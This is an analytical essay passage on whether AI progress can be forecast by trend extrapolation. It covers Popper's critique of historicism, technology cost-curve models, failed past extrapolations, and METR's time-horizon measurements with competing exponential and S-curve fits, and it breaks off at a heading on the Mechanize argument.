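The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* describes his view that science mostly makes conditional predictions, of the form "if X happens, Y will happen". Astronomers can predict an eclipse unconditionally because the solar system is isolated, stable and repetitive, but human society is none of these. Popper also distinguished universal laws from trends, which are facts about a particular place and period and can stop or reverse when the conditions behind them change.

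Farnam Street's *The Central Mistake of Historicism* reprints Popper's example of a trend Karl Marx saw, the accumulation of "means of production" such as factories and machines. Popper wrote that we should hardly expect it to continue in a rapidly shrinking population. He advised anyone who relies on a trend to keep imagining conditions under which it would disappear. Such conditions are easy to imagine for the growth of AI compute, which depends on investors paying for far more chips each year.

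A forecaster can accept all this and still extrapolate. If the conditions behind a trend seldom change, the trend will usually continue, and past records can show how often. Popper agreed that observing trends can be useful. Forecasters need trends that are reliable enough for their purpose, not laws of social development. Hudelson, one of Popper's critics, argued in 1980 that Popper had not shown such laws to be impossible.

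The reliability of extrapolation is hard to judge from one technology's history. Popper wrote that even the most careful observation of one caterpillar would not help us predict that it will become a butterfly. Someone who has watched other caterpillars can predict it easily, and we can likewise learn from comparing technologies. Many have cost records covering decades, so we can check whether their early trends predicted their later ones.

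Popper's other argument is that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history, and nobody can scientifically predict what people will discover, since predicting a discovery in full would mean making it now. He concluded that nobody can predict the course of history, and Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* quotes his claim to have shown this "for strictly logical reasons". But in a passage quoted in *Can we predict the future course of history?*, he accepts that social theories can be tested by predicting what will happen under certain conditions, and rules out historical prediction only so far as the growth of knowledge affects the outcome. Advanced AI probably depends on discoveries that nobody has made yet, so his argument applies to it.

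We can sometimes predict the effect of discoveries without knowing what they will be. Gordon Moore did not need to know how engineers would double the number of transistors on a chip to predict that they would. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) found that long-term cost trends tend to be consistent, and that a forecaster can extend them without knowing anything about the inventions behind them.

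*Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from AI. In 1995 the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965. By extending the line, they correctly predicted that a program would overtake Kasparov in 1997.

This reply is strongest when a trend comes from steady, small advances. It is weaker when the outcome requires one particular idea, because finding other ideas does not show that anyone will find that one.

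### Which past cases to count

To estimate a probability from past cases, a forecaster must decide which cases resemble the new one. These cases are its reference class. Any event belongs to many reference classes, which can give very different probabilities. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing among them the reference-class problem.

Farmer and Lafond's data show how much the choice can matter. They collected cost records for 66 technologies and tested, at the 10% significance level, whether each had become cheaper. Sorting their results by industry gives the following shares.

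| Reference class | Technologies with significantly falling costs |
|---|---|
| All technologies | 53 of 66 (80%) |
| Computer and electronic hardware | 4 of 4 (100%) |
| Chemicals | 39 of 43 (91%) |
| Energy, including fuels | 4 of 10 (40%) |

A forecaster who classed nuclear power as a typical new technology would have given its cost an 80% chance of falling, but only 40% if they had classed it as a source of energy. Even the narrower class would have been little help, because the costs of energy sources have followed very different trends. Farmer and Lafond report that the price of solar modules fell by a factor of about 2,330 between 1956 and 2013, while the cost of nuclear electricity generally doubled or tripled. The price of coal has shown no long-term trend in 150 years.

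AI raises the same problem. Its prospects look excellent if we class it with computer hardware, but less certain if we class it with attempts to build something nobody has built before. Those attempts include powered flight, which succeeded, and commercial fusion power, which researchers have pursued since the 1950s without success so far.

A forecaster can try several plausible reference classes and trust only the conclusions that hold in all of them. Farmer and Lafond use a more precise method, estimating each technology's rate of improvement from its own record and using the other technologies only to learn how far such forecasts tend to miss. They assume, and could test, that forecast errors for solar power and transistors follow the same pattern after adjusting for how much each cost fluctuates. They don't need to assume that solar power will improve as fast as transistors.

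### A random walk with drift

Let yₜ be the natural logarithm of a technology's cost in year t. Farmer and Lafond's basic model is

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ,

where μ, the drift, is the average yearly change and nₜ is a random shock with mean zero and standard deviation K. If the cost falls by about 10% a year, μ is about −0.1. This model is called a random walk with drift. It differs from a straight line with random scatter around it, where an unusually expensive year has no effect on later ones. In a random walk, each year's change starts from the latest cost, so the shocks accumulate.

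To forecast the cost τ years ahead, the forecaster estimates μ from the last m yearly changes and extends it from the latest value. There are two sources of error. The τ future shocks each have variance K², so together they contribute τK². The estimate of μ is also uncertain, with variance K²/m. Extending it over τ years multiplies the error by τ, and therefore its variance by τ². Adding the two gives

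error variance = K²(τ + τ²/m).

With 20 past changes, the factor in brackets is 5 + 25/20 = 6.25 for a forecast five years ahead and 20 + 400/20 = 40 for one twenty years ahead. The typical error is proportional to the square root of this factor, so it is about 2.5 times as large at twenty years as at five. The two sources of error contribute equally to the variance at twenty years, and beyond that most of it comes from uncertainty about the rate of improvement.

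The formula assumes that the forecaster knows K, but in practice the forecaster also has to estimate K from the m past changes. This multiplies the expected squared error, measured relative to the estimated K², by (m − 1)/(m − 3), an increase of about 12% when m is 20.

Farmer and Lafond tested the method by hindcasting, which means forecasting from a past date using only the data available then. For each of the 53 technologies whose costs had fallen significantly, and from each possible starting year, they used the previous five yearly changes to forecast the cost in every later year on record, up to 20 years ahead. They divided the error of each of the resulting 6,391 forecasts by an estimate of that technology's K. This let them compare milk, whose cost fell about 2% a year, with transistors, whose cost fell nearly 40% a year.

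The errors grew with the length of the forecast much as the formula implies, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. This seems to be because shocks persist, so a year of unusually fast progress tends to be followed by another. Farmer and Lafond therefore let 63% of each year's shock carry over into the next year's change. They chose that figure to fit the errors, so the match in overall size is not independent evidence for the model. But the same figure fit well at almost every forecast length from one year to twenty, when it could easily have fit some lengths and not others.

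The test shows that forecasters can know roughly how uncertain a cost forecast is, but not that the forecast will be accurate. Solar modules had a drift of −0.10 and a K of 0.15. With 20 years of data, the central forecast would be for their price to fall to 14% of its current level in the next 20 years. Allowing for persistent shocks, there would be about a two-in-three chance of the true price falling between 4% and 49% of the current level. The direction of the trend is much easier to predict than its size. Using 33 past changes, Farmer and Lafond gave solar modules only about a 5% chance of costing at least as much in 2030 as in 2013.

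Faster progress was also harder to predict. Across the 53 technologies, K was roughly 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement, so a technology improving at a rate of 0.5 had yearly shocks about four times as large as one improving at 0.1. Progress tended to be slightly slower than predicted in forecasts more than 11 years ahead, although few records were long enough to test this well. Longer records improved the forecasts, which suggests that rates of improvement changed rarely enough for old data to remain useful.

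### Forecasting from time or from production

Farmer and Lafond's method models improvement as a function of time, whereas an older rule, Wright's law, relates it to how much has been produced. In 1936 the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright found that the cost of building an aircraft fell by a constant percentage each time the total number built doubled. Researchers have since found the same pattern in many other products.

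Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, express the law as

yₜ − yₜ₋₁ = ω(xₜ − xₜ₋₁) + ηₜ,

where y is again the logarithm of cost, x is the logarithm of cumulative production, ω measures how strongly cost responds to production, and ηₜ is a random shock. For solar modules, ω is about −0.38. Each doubling of cumulative production therefore multiplies the price by 2^(−0.38), or 0.77, which is a fall of 23%.

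Lafond and colleagues compared Wright's law with simple extrapolation over time on 51 technologies, nearly all from the earlier study. They gave Wright's law a large advantage by assuming the forecaster already knew future production. Even so, its forecasts were only slightly better.

This is because production of these technologies tended to grow exponentially, and cumulative production grew even more smoothly, since adding up the years evens out the fluctuations. If the logarithm of cumulative production rises by the same amount r every year, Wright's law predicts that the logarithm of price will drift by a constant ωr a year. For solar modules, r was about 0.318 and ωr was −0.121, the same drift that Lafond and colleagues measured directly from prices.

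The two rules give different forecasts only when the growth of production changes. If r halved for solar modules, extrapolation over time would predict that their price falls to 9% of today's level in 20 years, while Wright's law would predict 30%. Past data give little evidence about which is right, because production has usually grown roughly exponentially. Even where cost follows production closely, falling costs may be causing production to rise, since people buy more of a product when it gets cheaper. Lafond and colleagues also cite research on fields where costs kept falling exponentially even though experience, measured by patents, did not grow exponentially. This is evidence against Wright's law as a complete explanation.

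Forecasts of AI progress have the same ambiguity, because AI's abilities and compute have both grown steadily. If compute drives the trend, as Whitfill and colleagues assume, a trend line fitted to dates will look reliable until compute starts growing at a different rate.

### What cost records leave out

Farmer and Lafond tested their method only on technologies that had become cheaper. They left out 13 others, including nuclear power, crude oil and American corn. That is reasonable for a study of improving technologies, but they used each technology's whole record to decide which were improving, which a forecaster in the past could not have done. The test may have excluded some technologies that improved for years and then got worse, so it probably makes reversals look rarer than they are.

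Their results barely changed when they removed half of the technologies at random, but this check doesn't help if the original collection was unrepresentative. The records came mostly from published studies, and researchers seldom study the costs of a product that never sold well. Lafond and colleagues acknowledge that their own data, which overlap heavily with this collection, probably have a strong bias of this kind. The collection is also less varied than it may appear, because 39 of the 53 technologies are chemicals. Much of the chemical data came from a book published in 1972, a year before the oil crisis made many of the industry's raw materials much more expensive.

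The biggest limitation of these records for forecasting AI is that they track the cost of things people could already make. Falling transistor prices do not show when computers will be able to do something new. Russell and Norvig could predict a chess victory because chess ratings cover both people and programs, so the world champion's rating was a clear target. They were also forecasting only two years ahead.

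Gruetzemacher and colleagues note that most other attempts to forecast AI have not been very effective, perhaps because their targets were vaguer. The most common target was machine intelligence in general, which had no comparable scale. The tests by Farmer and Lafond therefore reasonably support a forecast that chips will keep getting cheaper, which is part of premise 3. They provide very little support for premise 4, that improvement will reach advanced AI before it levels off.

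### Extrapolations that failed

The historian Henry Adams extended a trend in coal much further than the data allowed. Fisher and Severini recount that he based a "Law of Acceleration" on the doubling rate of coal extraction and later applied it to human thought. In 1904 Adams estimated that the useful power the world obtained from coal had doubled about every ten years between 1840 and 1900. At that rate, it would have grown almost 6,000-fold between 1900 and 2025 (2^12.5 ≈ 5,800). The world now mines only about ten times as much coal as in 1900. Power stations get several times as much useful energy from each tonne as the engines of 1900 did, so the total increase is probably no more than a hundredfold.

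In 1909 Adams calculated when thought would reach its limit by assuming that each phase of history lasts the square root of the previous phase's length in years. If a mechanical phase had lasted 300 years and ended in 1900, the next two phases would last about 17 and four years, putting the limit in 1921. If it lasted 400 years and ended in 2000, the next two would last 20 and about 4.5 years, putting the limit in 2025. Moving the assumed end of the mechanical phase by a century therefore shifted the result by about a century. Adams had defined the phases himself, and nobody knew how to measure the quantity he was forecasting.

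The speed of passenger aircraft is a better test, because the early trend was real and easy to measure. The Douglas DC-3, which entered airline service in 1936, cruised at roughly 300 km/h. The Boeing 707, introduced in 1958, cruised at roughly 900 km/h. If speeds had kept tripling every 22 years, airliners would have reached about 24,000 km/h in 2024, but they still cruise at about 900 km/h.

Faster passenger flight was possible, since Concorde carried passengers at twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003. But it burned far more fuel per passenger than ordinary jets, and the United States and other countries banned supersonic airliners from flying over land because of the noise. Most passengers preferred a cheaper ticket to a shorter flight. According to Fisher and Severini, the inventor Ray Kurzweil argues that when one technology levels off, another takes over, so overall progress stays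 exponential. Jets did replace propellers in this way, but no newer technology has replaced jets yet.

Forecasts of the cost of nuclear power failed for a different reason: they relied on the record of other industries. Farmer and Lafond report that forecasts in the United States were too low by roughly a factor of three for several decades. Many supporters expected nuclear power to become cheaper with experience, as other technologies had, but its costs generally rose, partly because the public and regulators demanded safer plants. Once nuclear power had some history of its own, extending the trend in its actual costs would have given a more accurate forecast than the experts did.

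Farmer and Lafond noted in 2015 that solar energy could supply 20% of the world's energy consumption by 2027 if it kept growing at its past rate, but this extrapolation failed. In 2024 solar supplied only about 7% of the world's electricity, and electricity is about a fifth of the energy that people use. Solar output still grew quickly, but more slowly than before. Farmer and Lafond offered the 20% figure as a simple illustration, and they had tested their method on costs, not on quantities produced. However, the expert scenario they compared it with, in which solar panels generate 16% of electricity in 2050, now looks too cautious.

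Forecasters can also expect a trend to level off sooner than it does. In 2005 Theodore Modis fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected the share of people online to settle at about 72%. Fisher and Severini put the share in the United States at about 92% and still rising. Modis presented his figure as a rough illustration rather than a scientific forecast, but the example shows how hard it is to estimate where growth will stop before it has slowed.

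These cases suggest that extrapolation is most likely to fail under the following conditions:

- The forecast looks much further ahead than the record goes back.
- The trend depends on something that cannot keep growing, such as spending or a share of a market.
- Further improvement is possible, but costs more than people will pay for it.
- The forecaster borrows a trend from technologies that differ in some important way.
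- The trend is in one quantity and the forecast is about another.

Demand for what AI systems produce still exceeds what developers can supply, so AI has not reached the point that airliners reached in the 1960s. But spending on compute cannot keep growing at its recent rate for many more years. Also, the tests on which AI has improved fastest consist mainly of well-specified tasks, while advanced AI would have to do most intellectual work.

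The record of AI's time horizon is also short. It goes back only to 2019, so a forecast for 2040 extends twice as far ahead as the data go back. If the time horizon behaved like a random walk with yearly steps, m would be 7 and τ would be 14, so the variance factor would be 14 + 196/7 = 42, compared with about 1.14 for a forecast one year ahead. The 2040 forecast would therefore have a typical error about six times as large as the one-year forecast, and two-thirds of its error variance would come from not knowing the underlying rate.

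## Whether the measured rise in AI ability is levelling off

Premise 4 requires advanced AI to arrive before AI's improvement levels off. The best-known evidence is METR's record of the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that an AI system completes half the time. In March 2025 the best models had a horizon of about an hour. By November 2026 the best models had horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of tasks. The horizon doesn't appear to be levelling off, but an S-curve also looks exponential in its early stages, and an hour of human work may not be a consistent unit of ability.

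### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first finds out how long each task takes people. It hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and asks them to work as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an AI system then attempts each task six times with the same instructions, and a program scores the results.

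METR fits a curve relating the AI system's chance of success to the length of the task:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where p is the chance of success, t is the task's length, β sets how sharply success declines on longer tasks, and h is the time horizon. When t equals h, the chance is one half. Demanding more reliability shortens the horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced the method, found that horizons at 80% success were about a fifth as long as those at 50%.

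A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person about two hours. The AI system usually finishes them several times faster. Its chance of success is about even across tasks of that length, but it varies from task to task. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded at a third of the tasks of roughly that length, always failed at a third, and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR times come to each task without any background, so "two hours" means two hours for a new employee or a freelancer. Someone who already knew the project would probably be faster.

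The measurements are least certain for the strongest models, because few people have completed the longest tasks under timed conditions. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228. Of the 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, METR had timed people on only five and estimated how long the rest would take.

### What METR has reported

The revision also changed the measured rate of progress. This table gives the number of days the time horizon took to double.

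| Models released | Original 170 tasks | Revised 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 | 196 (with the old estimates for models before 2023) |
| Since 2023 | 165 | 131 |
| Since 2024 | 109 | 89 |

The top row shows the seven-month doubling time that METR announced in March 2025. Growth has been faster in recent years on both sets of tasks.

The revised tasks soon became too easy as well. METR called them "nearly saturated" in a February 2026 progress report, and from May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. For *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues therefore used new, harder tasks with checkable answers. They found horizons of up to 27 hours, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

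The difference between a doubling time of 3.6 months (about 110 days) and the 89 days in the table does not show that progress has slowed. Changing the tasks moved the estimate for a single period from 109 days to 89, and METR has since changed the tasks again.

METR's estimate of the doubling time is more reliable than its estimates of the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, repeated the analysis without treating the human completion times as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. Multiplying every task's length by the same factor changes all the horizons proportionally, so it doesn't change their growth rate. An error that varied with task length would distort the trend. For example, if the people METR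 timed on harder tasks were more skilled than those it timed on easier ones, the harder tasks would look shorter than they are, and the trend would understate progress.

The trend is similar on a separate benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems, where time horizons have doubled about every five months since GPT-4, according to *WeirdML Time Horizons*. But Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 38 hours on that benchmark, compared with about 12 hours on METR's tasks.

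### Why early data cannot settle the shape

The standard S-curve is

S(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀))),

where K is the ceiling, t₀ is the midpoint and r is the early growth rate. Long before the midpoint, S is almost equal to the exponential K·e^(r(t − t₀)). Let x be the value of that exponential as a share of the ceiling, so x = e^(r(t − t₀)). Then S = Kx/(1 + x), the exponential is Kx, and dividing one by the other gives

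S-curve ÷ exponential = 1/(1 + x).

| Position | x | S-curve falls short of the exponential by |
|---|---|---|
| Five doublings before the midpoint | 1/32 | 3% |
| Three doublings before | 1/8 | 11% |
| One doubling before | 1/2 | 33% |
| At the midpoint | 1 | 50% |
| Two doublings after | 4 | 80% |

At any point, an S-curve's growth rate has fallen by the same percentage that the curve lies below the exponential it first followed. A seven-month doubling time would therefore have lengthened only to about eight months when the midpoint was still three doublings of that exponential away.

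METR can't measure time horizons precisely enough to detect an early slowdown. Its revised estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, was 320 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 170 to 729. An S-curve that initially matches an exponential is at half the exponential's value by its midpoint, and even that gap would be about as large as the measurement error for a single model. Combining results from many models reduces the uncertainty only if their errors are independent, which they may not be, because METR tests all the models on largely the same tasks.

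Suppose the time horizon is following an S-curve with a ceiling of 216 hours, a little over five working weeks, and is now 24 hours, whereas exponential growth would have brought it to 27. Nobody could tell 24 hours from 27 with current methods. Yet by the time the exponential had doubled three more times, it would have reached 216 hours and the S-curve only 108, with at most one doubling left. An AI system that stopped at the ceiling might transform software development but still be unable to run a year-long research project.

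METR does not fit an S-curve because it has seen no sign of slowing and because, with data from only the early part of the curve, small changes in the data produce very different estimates of the ceiling. The second reason is a good reason to distrust any particular estimate, but not to believe that there is no ceiling.

### An S-curve fitted to METR's data

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, February 2026) is the most direct challenge to METR's exponential. The paper fits an S-curve to the horizons of 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The curve's inflection point, where growth is fastest, fell on 6 June 2025, so by this estimate growth had already begun to slow. METR had earlier fitted an S-curve and found an inflection point far in the future.

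The S-curve matched the data much better than METR's exponential, with a mean squared error of 27 against 340. But this comparison favours the S-curve, because it has an extra parameter and because Ge and colleagues chose its parameters to minimise squared errors in the horizon itself, while METR minimised errors in the horizon's logarithm. An error of 20% is 24 seconds for a model with a two-minute horizon and 36 minutes for one with a three-hour horizon. When squared, the second error counts 8,100 times as much as the first. The S-curve therefore mainly reflects the last few models, while METR's method gives equal percentage errors the same weight in 2019 as in 2025.

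Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair, and that they tested the curves only on the data used to fit them. They call continued exponential growth plausible and their own result an equally plausible alternative. They mainly wanted to show how fragile the exponential forecast is.

They also proposed an explanation for a coming slowdown. On this account, a language model's ability comes from its basic training and from later training in reasoning, which began with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024. They model the time horizon as

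h = γ₁ · b · (1 + γ₂ · r),

where b is basic ability, r is reasoning ability, and γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each contributes. For models without reasoning training, r is zero. When Ge and colleagues made both b and r S-curves in time, the inflection points fell in November 2024 for basic ability and June 2026 for reasoning. Reasoning thus took over just as basic ability began to slow, which kept the total growing quickly. The resulting forecast stays close to METR's until about July 2026 and then flattens.

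Epoch AI's finding that reasoning models follow a separate trend gives this split some independent support but does not show when their progress will end. The June 2026 date came from fitting half an S-curve to about a year of reasoning models, so METR's warning about unstable ceilings applies to it.

### How many S-curves there will be

Ge and colleagues prove a theorem about what happens when several technologies multiply one another's effects. Let σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), the S-curve with a ceiling of 1, and consider the product of k such curves with midpoints spaced α apart:

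f(x) = σ(x − α) · σ(x − 2α) · … · σ(x − kα), with α at least 2.

Up to x = 0, f stays within a factor of five of an exponential with growth rate k. It keeps growing between the midpoints. After the last midpoint, f lies between 1/4 and 1, so it can at most quadruple.

The growth rate of a product is the sum of the growth rates of its factors. Each S-curve contributes a rate of about 1 before its midpoint and about 0 well after it, so the total is roughly the number of technologies that have not yet reached their midpoints. As three technologies pass their midpoints in turn, the rate falls from 3 to 2 to 1 to 0. The doubling time rises to one and a half times its original length, then to three times, and then growth stops.

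This product's growth never speeds up, but the time horizon's doubling time has fallen from about seven months to less than four. The theorem therefore can't describe the whole record if all the technologies were growing from the start. Growth can speed up in the fitted model when something new arrives, because reasoning is absent from the early AI models and multiplies ability by 1 + γ₂r once it appears.

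Kurzweil argues that a new technology takes over when an old one levels off, which also implies a series of S-curves. In his account of computing, electromechanical calculators gave way to relays, then to vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. He draws the opposite conclusion from Ge and colleagues mainly because his series keeps going, while the series in their theorem is finite.

In Kurzweil's version, if a new technology arrives every T months and raises the ceiling by a factor of c, the long-run doubling time is T/log₂(c). If each technology raises the ceiling eightfold, which is three doublings, a new one must arrive every 21 months to sustain a doubling time of seven months, or about every 11 months to sustain a doubling time of 3.6 months.

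A curve fitted to past horizons cannot show whether successors to current AI methods will arrive. Ge and colleagues acknowledge this and leave the question to experts in the field. Kurzweil's list of past successors in computing is some evidence that successors tend to appear, but he chose computing because they did appear there. Passenger jets, for example, still have no successor.

How rare the necessary advances are also depends on what counts as an advance. Ge and colleagues look for a breakthrough as important as reasoning. But in reinforcement learning, a larger model can exceed a smaller one's performance ceiling, so the single S-curve for reasoning could consist of many smaller curves, and ordinary engineering might be enough to start the next one. New curves would then arrive more reliably, but they would also depend more on the supply of compute.

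### How the forecasts have fared

These forecasts are recent, but horizons have grown fast enough to test them. An S-curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. METR originally estimated horizons of 94 minutes for o3, released in April 2025, and 109 minutes for Grok 4, released in July, so an inflection in June implies a ceiling of around 3 hours 20 minutes. The two-part model gives a higher limit. Its forecast for July 2026 was about five hours, close to METR's trend, but it allowed horizons to little more than double after that.

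If the horizon doubled every seven months from one hour in March 2025, as in METR's trend, it would reach 2^(20/7), or about 7 hours, by November 2026. A forecaster who treats progress as a random walk would instead start from the latest value, Claude Opus 4.5's 320 minutes in November 2025. At the same growth rate, that would reach about 17 hours by November 2026.

Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that in January 2026 she expected a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, because growth seemed to have sped up. She gave an 80% chance that it would be above 15 hours and a 20% chance that it would be above 40.

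| Forecast | Time horizon in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Single S-curve (Ge and colleagues) | just over 3 hours |
| Seven-month doubling from March 2025 | 7 hours |
| Two-part S-curve (Ge and colleagues) | about 10 hours |
| Seven-month doubling from November 2025 | 17 hours |
| Cotra's median | 24 hours |
| Measured (Kinniment and colleagues) | up to 27 hours |

The single S-curve failed first. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 on the original tasks was 289 minutes, already above the curve's ceiling, though the confidence interval extended well below it. Eleven days after the date on Ge and colleagues' preprint, METR added an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The confidence interval was very wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, but even its lower end was above the ceiling.

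When extended from March 2025, METR's long-run trend was also too low, by nearly a factor of four. If the tasks had stayed the same, growth from 1 to 27 hours in 20 months would mean a doubling time of 4.2 months. The evidence therefore counts against a constant seven-month doubling, but it points to faster growth, whereas Ge and colleagues expected slower growth.

The tasks changed, however. When METR revised them in January 2026, GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55%, while that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. The 27-hour figure comes from even newer tasks. Differences of this size could explain the gap between 17 and 27 hours, and Cotra's close result was partly luck, but such differences could not plausibly explain the gap between 3 and 27 hours.

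The two-part model predicts a plateau only if there are no further breakthroughs, so Ge and colleagues could defend it by arguing that one may have happened since. METR's view that AI's own contribution explains most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic would support this. But Ge and colleagues give no way to identify a breakthrough except by its effect on the curve, and if any continued growth counts as evidence of one, no result could contradict the model.

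Two specific predictions of an early plateau were wrong, and measurements still show no sign of one. But this is little evidence for or against a ceiling at several hundred hours or beyond because, as the S-curve formula shows, horizons would have looked much the same so far either way.

### What the vertical axis measures

All these forecasts measure ability in hours of human work. The same progress can have a different shape on another scale. Take METR's formula with β = 1, which is roughly consistent with the fivefold gap between its 50% and 80% horizons. If the horizon quadruples repeatedly, the chance of completing a four-hour task changes like this:

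| Time horizon | Logarithm of the horizon (base 2) | Success on a four-hour task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0 | 20% |
| 4 hours | 2 | 50% |
| 16 hours | 4 | 80% |
| 64 hours | 6 | 94% |

The first column grows exponentially, the second rises in a straight line, and the third follows an S-curve. Scores on a benchmark of four-hour tasks would level off even if the time horizon kept doubling at the same rate. Exponential growth in the time horizon also doesn't mean that ability is growing exponentially in any deeper sense.

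The horizon is a useful scale only if longer tasks are harder for AI in a regular way. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this with METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. METR's method assumes that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of a task's length. They replaced that line with a flexible curve f:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = a − b · f(log₂ t),

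where a is the AI system's ability and b is the same for all systems. The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. The curve can bend wherever the data require, as long as longer tasks never become easier on average.

The typical difficulty of a task for AI systems barely rose as task length increased from 2 to 30 minutes. Outside that range, difficulty rose roughly as METR assumes. A rise in the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes therefore took much less improvement than a rise from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold and look the same on METR's chart. Nguyen and Fithian's method predicted success on tasks left out of the fitting better than the standard approach did by all 12 of their measures, though the differences were small.

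This weakens one part of the evidence for acceleration. METR put GPT-4's horizon at a little under four minutes and that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, at an hour. Three of the roughly four doublings between them lie in the flat stretch, where a small gain in ability adds a lot to the horizon. But the flat stretch can't explain the growth since Claude 3.7 Sonnet, because the best models had already passed 30 minutes by then.

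Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend. When they plotted each system's ability directly and rescaled it, the result almost exactly matched the logarithm of METR's horizons. On this scale, ability has risen steadily rather than exponentially. They caution that the relation between length and difficulty may change again for tasks longer than those METR had. If difficulty barely rose between 30 and 300 hours, horizons would rise sharply with little real improvement in AI. If difficulty rose steeply, horizons would plateau because of the tasks, even while AI kept improving.

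Gregory Lewis argues that general ability has no proper scale. Suppose your chance of outscoring a friend on a mathematics test rises from 50% to 73% and then to 88%. Each step adds one unit to the logarithm of the odds, but it would be strange to conclude that you gained the same amount of mathematical ability each time. IQ has the same problem. The scale's designers defined the gap between 85 and 100 as equal to the gap between 115 and 130, but nobody has found that they represent equal differences in intelligence.

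Lewis's argument also applies to indices that combine scores from many benchmarks, because statistical assumptions determine their intervals. The time horizon and one such index both began growing faster in 2024, and researchers sometimes cite this as mutual confirmation. But both measures could share an error, because developers and evaluators choose benchmarks with current models in mind.

If Lewis is right, whether ability is growing exponentially or levelling off depends on the scale used to measure it. But stretching or compressing a scale doesn't change the order of the points on it, so the choice of scale doesn't affect whether one system outperforms another, or a person, on a given task. Premise 4 is about crossing a threshold of that kind, so the inevitability argument doesn't need a particular scale. Lewis's argument does undermine using a smooth line to predict when AI will cross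 the threshold, because the remaining distance depends on the scale.

### Work that needs judgement

The threshold for advanced AI includes many kinds of work that METR's main tasks leave out. METR designs those tasks to be self-contained, with clear instructions and results that a program can score. Most jobs involve other people and have goals that are harder to check. METR reports that AI systems did worse on its messier tasks, and substantially worse when people judged the work as a whole.

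The tasks also resemble the ones AI developers train on. *How to game the METR plot* pointed out that only 14 of the original tasks were in a range of lengths important for ranking the models of the time. Most of these were machine-learning or cybersecurity exercises, which developers were already targeting for commercial reasons. Completing one or two more could lengthen a model's horizon considerably. The larger set of tasks reduces this problem, but a computer can still check the answers, so similar tasks are suitable for reinforcement learning.

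In November 2026 METR added tasks without simple answers. In one, models had to design new tests of AI systems, which METR's researchers then assessed. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another, models had to score philosophical arguments, and they did worse than people. Kinniment and colleagues nevertheless found that models were improving on tasks that are hard to score. These are only a few tasks, and people's ratings are less consistent than a program's. But designing good tests is a normal part of AI research, so the models' failure to do so is relevant to forecasts in which AI takes over that research.

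Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six recent models tasks from Epoch AI's own staff work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra score about the same on Epoch AI's index of benchmarks, but Astra scored 17 points lower out of 100 on these tasks.

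Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tries to measure the difference in hours, using figures OpenAI and Google have published on how AI performs in their own research work. He calculates that, at 80% success, the horizons implied by benchmarks are 33 times as long as those inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as those inside Google. He had no METR measurements for these models, so he estimated their METR horizons from another index, which adds a good deal of uncertainty. He also considers the objection that real work may include tasks nobody could complete. If a tenth of the tasks are impossible, an AI system has to complete 89% of the others to reach 80% overall, so its horizon will look much shorter.

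A 33-fold gap is about five doublings. If horizons on real work are growing as fast as those on METR's tasks, they will reach today's benchmark level in about 18 months at a doubling time of 3.6 months, or three years at seven. The gap would then delay forecasts without overturning them. METR's earlier comparison of fields supports this reading, since it found similar exponential trends from very different starting points. However, Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the benchmark trend implies. Four months at one company is too short to establish a trend. But if the difference in growth rates persists, the gap will widen, and the time horizon on checkable tasks could keep doubling for years while AI remained well short of people at other work.

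## The argument that incentives make advanced AI unavoidable

AI has improved while companies kept paying for chips and researchers, so the record of its improvement can't show what would happen if people decided to stop. Premise 5 of the inevitability argument, that no realistic set of human choices would prevent advanced AI, therefore needs separate support. The strongest attempt to provide it is *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025). The three founded Mechanize, a company working to fully automate the economy, and their essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs there. They benefit if talented people believe them, which is a reason to check their evidence carefully but not to reject it.

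### The Mechanize argument

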